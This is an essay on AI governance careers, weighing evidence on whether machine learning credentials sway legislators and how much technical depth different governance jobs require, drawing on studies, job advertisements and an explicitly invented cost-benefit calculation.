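Legislators don't rely mainly on strangers' degrees when deciding how to vote. In interviews going back to the 1970s, they have told political scientists that they look to colleagues they trust, and that this matters in somewhere between 40% and 75% of votes. Legislators who trust each other tend to agree anyway, so the interviews can't show how often one changes another's mind.

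Adam Zelizer tested whether briefings influence legislators while he was a graduate student, working as an unpaid intern for a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs in an unnamed southern state. In 2015 and again in 2016, he prepared one-page reports on 16 veterans' bills. He briefed each legislator in person on four bills chosen at random, then tracked which bills the legislators cosponsored. Most shared an office suite with one or two colleagues, usually friends, so he could also see whether a briefing affected officemates who hadn't received it.

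Legislators cosponsored 10.4% of bills when neither they nor an officemate had been briefed, 20.8% when they had been briefed, and 19.1% when only an officemate had. These gaps overstate the effect of briefings because, by chance, Zelizer briefed legislators on more of the popular bills in 2016. An analysis in the supplementary materials for Zelizer's *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2018) adjusts for differences between bills and estimates that a briefing raised cosponsorship by 5.3 percentage points and an officemate's briefing raised it by 3.6.

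So about one briefing in twenty won a cosponsor, and the briefings also influenced legislators' officemates. Zelizer told the political scientist Matt Grossmann that this indirect effect was about 60% as large as the direct one. The indirect effect is less certain than that figure suggests, because it depends heavily on the 2016 results. In the same supplementary materials, the 2015 experiment on its own shows no effect on legislators who were the only ones in their office without a briefing.

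Zelizer had no credential in veterans' policy that legislators are likely to have noticed, but he had a desk in their building, a connection to a group they belonged to, and a page of relevant facts. In 2016 he also had an advocate from a veterans' organisation give some of the briefings, which is the nearest thing here to a test of whether the messenger matters. Before adjustment, Zelizer's briefings raised cosponsorship by 16.7 points and the advocate's by 1.4. After adjusting for differences between bills and between legislators, the effects were 4.4 and 0.7 points, each with a standard error of nearly 4. The advocate may have been less persuasive, but the experiment was too small to show it.

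Members of the US Congress also follow colleagues who know a subject. Fong (2020), in *Expertise, Networks, and Influence in Congress*, studied members who joined a committee mid-session, usually because somebody had died, resigned or moved. Colleagues who had often cosponsored the newcomer's bills already agreed with the newcomer 73% of the time, and they began voting with the newcomer on 3.9 more votes a session on that committee's subjects. The newcomer became an expert by sitting through hearings and reading bills, and the colleagues who followed already liked the newcomer's judgement.

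Both studies support the premise that legislators rely on cues, but the cue was usually the position of someone they knew. An outside researcher's machine learning degree would have to help indirectly, by persuading the one legislator or aide whom the others follow. *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow* (Zelizer, 2019) describes legislators as working in a social, collegial environment, where one changed mind can change others. A researcher might do better to find out whom legislators follow on AI than to add a credential to her biography.

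Zelizer's bills were uncontroversial and obscure, and he doubts that cues matter as much when a subject is prominent and legislators know more about it. AI is more prominent than those bills were, and industry groups now campaign on it. Political Science Now's *Who Do Members of Congress Receive Information from When Making Policies* describes a study of 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018, which found that partisan incentives seem to drive the choice of witnesses. A committee chair can find a well-qualified engineer to oppose a bill, and the other party can find one to support it, in which case their credentials cancel out.

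### Do officials defer too much to technologists?

Mittelsteadt, who was at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, thinks policymakers give machine learning credentials too much weight. In his essay, he argues that American officials have handed AI policy to computer scientists and Silicon Valley figures, leaving out people who understand labour markets, copyright, medicine or education.

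He bases this mainly on who sat on official bodies. By his count, 22 of the 26 members of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the White House, were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives. He says every member of the National Security Commission on AI was a computer scientist, a Silicon Valley insider or an official from a technical agency. Lynne Parker, a roboticist, had run the White House office that coordinated federal AI research.

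Mittelsteadt's categories are too broad. The security commission's vice-chairman, Robert Work, was a retired Marine officer and former deputy defence secretary, and another member, Mignon Clyburn, had been a communications regulator. Both fit only if the Pentagon and the Federal Communications Commission count as technical agencies. The categories also include executives, who can run a software company without knowing how to train a model. The counts are better evidence that policymakers in Washington value standing in the technology industry than that they defer to machine learning expertise.

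Mittelsteadt's best example of the harm is a report on a proposed National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers and students shared computing power, data and training. Congress required the 12 members of the task force to be technical experts. Their 104-page report explained in detail how to run the resource but, by Mittelsteadt's count, had only two paragraphs on the problem the resource was meant to solve. The task force assumed that the cost of computing keeps people out of AI and designed the resource on that basis. Mittelsteadt argues that whether it does is a question for economists, and that market research suggests it usually doesn't.

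The criticism of the two paragraphs is fair, since the task force seems to have answered a question before deciding whether it was the right one. But Congress had asked for a roadmap as well as a judgement on whether the idea was sensible, so any task force would have written a good deal about implementation. Barriers to starting a company also differ from barriers to academic research, because a start-up can raise money from investors to rent chips and a doctoral student can't. And a single report isn't enough to show that a panel with more economists would have done better. Mittelsteadt, whose complaint is about who leads, himself says that the task force didn't fail and that most government bodies still have too few technical staff.

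### Who holds the posts now

The White House no longer fits his description very well. In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of AI policy. Clayton is a lawyer and former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026) reports that he will lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI. According to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026), he will also run broad discussions of technology and economic policy.

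His predecessor, the investor David Sacks, moved in March to co-chair the president's council of science and technology advisers, according to The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. That council looks much more like the bodies Mittelsteadt counted. Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* reports that its members include the heads of Nvidia and Meta and a co-founder of Oracle.

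Technical people do lead CAISI, the centre that tests models. Its acting director, Arvind Raman, was dean of engineering at Purdue University (Financial Express, *Who is Arvind Raman*). The previous director, Chris Fall, had worked mostly in managing government science (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Unlike Burns, neither man is known for machine learning.

In a neighbouring field, the administration nominated the head of information security at the software company Palantir to run the federal cybersecurity agency. CyberScoop's *Trump picks Palantir’s LoSapio to head CISA* reports that the administration was thought to want somebody from a high-profile technology company. But working for Palantir may also lose him Democratic votes in the Senate.

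A famous company seems to impress this White House more than knowledge of machine learning does, and political trust probably matters more than either. A master's degree won't give a governance researcher the standing that Jensen Huang has. But these appointments are weak evidence about the kind of credibility most researchers need, because presidents choose senior officials for very different reasons than a legislative aide has for believing one briefing over another.

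### Earning a credential for its effect

A researcher who wants to build evaluations may find a machine learning degree worth the time for what it teaches, even if it impresses nobody. There is less reason to take one only to impress policymakers, because there is little evidence that it does. Recruiters say that employers like the degree, and officials clearly respond to some labels, but nobody has tested whether they respond to this one.

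There are easier ways to get policymakers' attention than earning a credential. 80,000 Hours says that one substantial, widely read analysis of a specific technical issue can quickly establish someone as credible, even without a long CV. That advice comes from the same recruiters and is no better tested, but readers can at least check an analysis for mistakes. The lawyer could also write with an engineer, who could answer a legislator's follow-up questions. A degree of her own wouldn't help her answer them if she had forgotten the course.

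The case for a machine learning degree is strongest at the start of a researcher's career, when she has no published work and an employer has to choose from 200 applications in an afternoon. The degree matters less as people get to know her. An aide who has relied on her briefings for two years can judge her by those briefings, which are much better evidence of her ability than a diploma.

The calculation about 100 advisers also shows what happens if many people seek credentials just to look credible. Of the 48 people with the degree, 16 knew the answer. If another 16 who didn't know it took the degree and learned nothing relevant, the share of degree holders who knew would fall from a third to a quarter. Each of the new degree holders would gain a little credibility, but the degree would be a worse guide to whom the legislator should trust.

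### Speaking beyond one's field

Suppose an engineer with five years' experience in recommendation algorithms moves into AI policy, and a senator's aide asks her whether a company's test for biological risk is any good. She has read the report and thinks the test is weak, but she has never built such a test herself. The aide introduces her to the senator as "one of the people who build these systems".

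Everything in that introduction may be loosely true, but the senator will probably give the researcher's opinion more weight than it deserves. The researcher should correct the introduction. A reasonable test is whether the senator would trust her as much after learning exactly what she had worked on. If not, she is relying on other people's authority, and she misleads the senator by staying silent, even though she has said nothing false.

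She might reply that her opinion is correct, and that if she is scrupulous about her credentials, she will lose to company lobbyists who use theirs freely. This argument has some force if she has checked her opinion with people who build such tests. But then she can say "three people who build these tests told me the same thing", which is a better reason to believe her than her old job. If she hasn't checked, she doesn't know that she is right. People outside their own subject are often badly placed to notice their mistakes, as Collins was when he marked down the physicists for answers that were more up to date than his own.

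Using a credential to get a meeting seems much less troubling than using it to win the argument. An aide who agrees to see a researcher because she was an engineer loses half an hour at worst, and can still judge what she says. The researcher can say which claims come from her own work, which come from her reading, and which are her political opinions. She should be especially careful with the opinions, because knowing how to train a model gives her no special authority on how much risk the public should accept or whether a company deserves a tax break.

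Mittelsteadt's essay uses his computer science credential twice, once fairly and once doubtfully. He mentions that he is a computer scientist when he says that computer scientists can't solve every problem in AI policy, which is fair because he is describing the limits of his own training. But his claim that the cost of computing is rarely a serious barrier to entry is about economics, so by his own argument readers should ask an economist about it.

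Caveats also get lost when people pass advice on. A senator who hears an engineer say "the test looks weak to me, but I have never built one" may tell a colleague only that an engineer called the test weak. If legislators copy one another as often as they say they do, many of the people who act on the engineer's opinion will never hear the caveat. The engineer can reduce this risk by writing the caveat in the same sentence as the conclusion and giving the senator's aide the name of someone who has built such a test.

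## How much technical depth different kinds of governance work need

How much technical knowledge someone needs for AI governance work depends on the task. A liability lawyer and an engineer who designs tamper-proof chips can both work in the field, but they need to know very different things about machines. Advice to the whole field, such as "learn to code" or "just read the papers", is therefore bound to be wrong for one of them.

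### A map of the technical problems

Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, sorted the unsolved technical problems of AI governance in two ways. One is by *target*, meaning the thing people want to govern: data, compute, models and algorithms, or deployment. The other is by *capacity*, meaning what somebody has to be able to do:

- **Assessment:** evaluate AI systems and their effects.
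- **Access:** let outsiders examine systems and data without an unacceptable loss of privacy.
- **Verification:** check what developers claim.
- **Security:** protect systems from theft and tampering.
- **Operationalisation:** turn legal and ethical aims into technical requirements.
- **Ecosystem monitoring:** follow how AI is developing and what it does to the world.

Each of the first four capacities applies to each target, which gives 16 combinations. For example, assessing models includes building reliable evaluations, and verifying compute includes proving where a chip is located. The last two apply to all targets at once.

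The paper also suggests problems for readers from seven technical backgrounds. It recommends 24 of its 38 problem areas to people who know machine learning theory, 17 to cryptographers, 12 to people who do applied machine learning and 11 to hardware engineers (many areas appear under several backgrounds). Proving a chip's location appears only under cryptography and hardware engineering, so a machine learning course would be the wrong preparation for it. Mapping the AI supply chain appears under none of the seven, perhaps because it resembles investigative journalism.

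The map covers only technical problems, and Reuel and colleagues accept that many governance problems may depend mainly on non-technical solutions, such as including affected countries in international decisions. It also doesn't show how well a person has to know each subject.

### Sorting tasks by degree of knowledge

Technical work in AI governance includes more than engineering. Some people build monitoring devices or protect model weights, while others forecast progress, write technical standards, advise policymakers, or choose which projects to fund. A funder may never build anything but still has to judge whether a proposal is feasible.

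The table below places nine tasks on the map and shows how much technical knowledge a researcher usually needs for each. These ratings are judgements that nobody has tested.

| Task | Place on the map | Degree of knowledge | What the researcher uses it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability law | Mostly outside it | Vocabulary, with technical literacy for some cases | Asking whether a careful developer would have found the fault |
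| International institutions | Mostly outside it | Vocabulary | Knowing which promises to ask an engineer about |
| Compute thresholds | Assessment of compute; operationalisation | Technical literacy, kept up to date | Predicting which models a number will cover |
| Forecasting | Ecosystem monitoring | Technical literacy, plus statistics and often some coding | Choosing which trends to measure and finding sound data |
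| Technical standards | Operationalisation | Interactional expertise | Writing requirements that engineers can carry out |
| Funding technical projects | Any part | Interactional expertise | Judging whether a plan could work |
| Review of evaluation reports | Assessment of models | Technical literacy for an occasional reader, hands-on experience for a full-time analyst | Deciding whether a low score means a weak model or a weak test |
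| Security of model weights | Security of models | Hands-on experience in information security | Finding weaknesses before a thief does |
| Verification hardware | Verification and security of compute | Hands-on experience in chip design or cryptography | Building a device that its owner can't fool |

Suppose a model helps somebody break into a hospital's computers and the patients sue the developer. Whether the developer took reasonable care depends partly on whether a cheap test would have revealed the danger. The liability lawyer has to know enough to ask that question, but an expert witness can tell the court what tests existed, and the other side can call a witness to disagree. The lawyer also has to know things that training a model won't teach her, namely who must prove what, whether the law treats software as a product, and what the developer's insurance covers.

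For work on international institutions, the technical depth needed depends on the question. A researcher who proposes voting rules for a new AI agency can rely on what she knows about diplomacy. If the agency has to enforce a limit on training compute, somebody must also determine whether inspectors could detect a violation. A device that counts a chip's operations would have to keep working in a building controlled by the country it monitors, reveal any tampering, and avoid exposing commercial secrets to the inspectors. The researcher can describe these requirements after some reading, but only an engineer can say whether a particular design meets them.

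Forecasting requires less engineering skill than it may seem to. Much of it consists of collecting figures and extending trends, as Heim did when he measured the growth of training compute. Forecasters still need to know which figures are comparable, and coding helps when there are thousands of them.

### What people hiring said in 2023

The best-known account of what employers want is *Some talent needs in AI governance* (Clarke, 2023). Clarke held semi-structured interviews with a small number of people who were hiring at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies, and spoke to two more people about technical work. The interviews with people hiring took about five hours altogether, according to *Aptitudes for AI governance work*.

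Every organisation wanted people who could work out concrete proposals for governments or AI companies. Such people were scarce because the job combines judging whether a policy would do good with knowing exactly what an official would have to do to carry it out. Their other needs differed:

- Research organisations wanted people who could run their own research programme with little supervision. They didn't require a scientific background, but they valued being comfortable with probability and statistics.
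- Think tanks wanted people who could write a memo quickly when a political opportunity arose. Candidates needed enough science to learn fast about subjects such as chip manufacturing.
- AI companies wanted people to develop the company's own policies, and others to build agreement for them among its staff.

The two people Clarke asked about technical work were short of researchers who could handle ill-defined questions, such as the one about decentralised training. They thought a team could contract out some of the better-defined work.

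Some interviewees also described where junior researchers fell short. Many knew too little about how governments make decisions, relevant areas of law, earlier cases such as American cybersecurity regulation, or how developers train leading models. Some wrote poorly or struggled to break a complicated question into useful parts. They also tended to spend too much effort learning who was working on what. Only the complaint about how developers train models concerns technical knowledge, and reading would fill that gap.

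Clarke calls these remarks anecdotal, and they are now more than three years old. The current advice from 80,000 Hours sounds more demanding, because it calls for programming skills and says that technical governance research takes many of the same skills as AI safety research. Most of the difference arises because Clarke asked mainly about governance work in general, while 80,000 Hours is describing its technical branch. Even there, 80,000 Hours says that people with substantial skills in another relevant area can fill some roles with much less technical depth. It also says that clear writing and the ability to brief busy people often matter more than technical skill in American government jobs.

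### Ten job advertisements

Job advertisements show what employers ask for. The ten counted here come from think tanks, a university, organisations that test models, and the British government. Nine had deadlines or posting dates between July 2025 and November 2026, and the tenth was a standing invitation to apply during 2026.

Three of the ten require coding. METR wanted technical staff to build and run its evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer* asked for experience writing Python and enough knowledge of machine learning to understand recent papers. A forecasting post in the Oxford Martin School's *Vacancies* asked for strong programming and statistics.

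None of the ten posts requires a degree in a technical subject. Another Oxford post, on verifying what data centres are computing, comes closest, calling for "doctoral-level or equivalent expertise" in a technical area of AI. The forecasting post requires a finished or nearly finished doctorate, but it can be in any relevant discipline.

Seven of the jobs call for research experience or proof of research ability. They include the three coding jobs, the Oxford verification post and a more senior version of it. The other two show that employers can want a strong researcher who isn't a programmer. GovAI asks for excellent past research and established expertise in a relevant field for its *Research Fellow* post, but sets no strict educational requirements. For its *Governance Researcher (Expression of Interest)* post, Apollo Research asks for at least six years' work experience and research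 that changed thinking in the candidate's field. The researcher must engage seriously with the technical literature and with colleagues' experiments, but the advertisement doesn't mention coding.

The remaining three are open to people who have never done research. LawAI wants a legal background for its *Research Scholar 2026* role and names liability and insurance law among the useful specialisms. UK AISI's *Strategy & Delivery Adviser* must be able to follow what a study is doing and why "without being a researcher". IAPS's *Researchers / Senior Researchers* join a think tank team that works on chip smuggling and hardware security, yet a year in journalism or intelligence analysis can qualify a candidate for the junior post, as can a year in chip design.

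Ten advertisements are too few to support a precise percentage. Even in a random sample, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. This sample wasn't random, and three of the advertisements come from one university and two from one British agency. Advertisements also leave out skills that employers take for granted. For example, the Oxford verification researchers probably write some code, even if their advertisement doesn't mention it.

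A different ten could easily have changed the result. Government AI bodies recruit for both technical and non-technical work. CAISI, the American testing centre, advertised for a computer scientist in February 2026, and a bachelor's degree in computer science was one way to meet the basic requirements. It has also sought a social scientist to manage its partnerships with AI companies and deliver technical guidelines. In Britain, UK AISI's *Research Scientist* required a strong machine learning background, while UK AISI's *Strategy Lead* required "a seasoned Whitehall operator". DG CONNECT (2026), the European Commission department that contains the AI Office, expects to fill about 40 contract posts in the Office in 2027. It invited separate applications from technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals.

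*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger sample. It used three years of AI safety and security jobs from the 80,000 Hours job board, which labels each job with its main skills. Research was listed for 43% of the jobs, policy for 24% and software engineering for 21%. Software engineering was listed for 33% of jobs at the British institute and 12% at other public bodies, and for 3% of leadership jobs of all kinds.

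These figures are also imperfect, because the board includes many jobs outside governance, employers fill some posts without advertising them, and a job can require some coding even if it isn't a main skill. Zurek notes that leaders may need technical knowledge that the labels don't record. Still, the small and large counts both suggest that most employers in and around the field are not looking for programmers, and that those who are tend to need them to test models or build systems.

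### What depth costs

A researcher who spends three months learning to build evaluations can't spend that time on administrative law, economics, writing, or learning how a ministry works. Clarke's interviewees complained mostly about gaps in these non-technical areas. For legal research, LawAI lists a computer science degree among the qualifications that might help a research fellow, but says candidates can be highly competitive without any of them.

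Technical roles, however, tend to pay more. At the British institute, the strategy adviser earns £44,620 to £52,090, while the research engineer on the same team earns at least £65,000. The engineer's basic salary at the lowest grade is £39,850, less than the adviser's, and a technical allowance of at least £25,150 makes up the rest. METR offered its technical staff between about $286,000 and $503,000, compared with $100,000 to $140,000 for a LawAI research scholar. These salaries mainly reflect what technology companies would pay the same engineers, so they are little evidence of whether a liability paper would be better if its author could code.

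Technical training can also help in ways that are hard to measure. A researcher may make useful contacts through it, or think of a policy that nobody else in the office would have. No study seems to have compared governance researchers who took such training with similar researchers who studied something else.

### An illustrative calculation

A rough calculation can at least show what the decision depends on. All the numbers below are invented. The benefit of learning something over the next three years, counted in weeks of work saved, is

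weeks saved = Q × d × m × h

Q is the number of questions the new knowledge would affect, d is how much it lowers the chance of an error on each, m is the chance that a colleague misses the error, and h is the harm done by an error that everyone misses. Suppose that learning cuts the chance of an error from 20% to 10%, so d is 0.1, and that each missed error does as much harm as losing 20 weeks of work.

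The liability lawyer answers 30 substantial questions in three years, and only three depend on exactly how somebody ran a test. An engineer reads her drafts and misses 30% of her errors. The analyst reviews 40 evaluation reports. Her colleagues rely on her for this subject, so they miss half of her errors.

| Who learns what | Questions affected | Chance a colleague misses an error | Weeks saved | Weeks spent learning |
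|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer learns to run evaluations | 3 | 30% | 1.8 | 12 |
| Lawyer learns to read evaluation reports | 10 | 30% | 6 | 4 |
| Lawyer studies administrative law | 25 | 30% | 15 | 12 |
| Analyst learns to run evaluations | 40 | 50% | 40 | 12 |

On these numbers, the analyst should get hands-on experience. The lawyer should instead learn to read the reports, because that takes a third of the time and helps with more of her questions. After that, studying administrative law is a much better use of 12 weeks than running evaluations.

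The harm from a missed error is the least certain number. A mistake in a journal article may do almost none, while a bad definition in a statute can affect a whole industry for years. If each missed error did 133 weeks' worth of harm, learning to run evaluations would prevent just enough harm to justify the lawyer's 12 weeks. But an engineer could cut the share of missed errors from 30% to 10% by spending a week on each of the three questions, which would prevent 16 weeks' worth of harm for three weeks of work. High stakes are a reason to have somebody competent check the work, but finding that person is often quicker than learning the skills.

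The analyst's result is less secure than it looks in the table. If her skills went out of date after a year, they would save only about 13 weeks, barely more than the training took. If a colleague already reran every test and missed only 5% of her errors, the training would save only four weeks and wouldn't be worth it. But that reasoning works only for one analyst at a time, because if everyone on the team relies on somebody else to rerun the tests, nobody will be able to do it.
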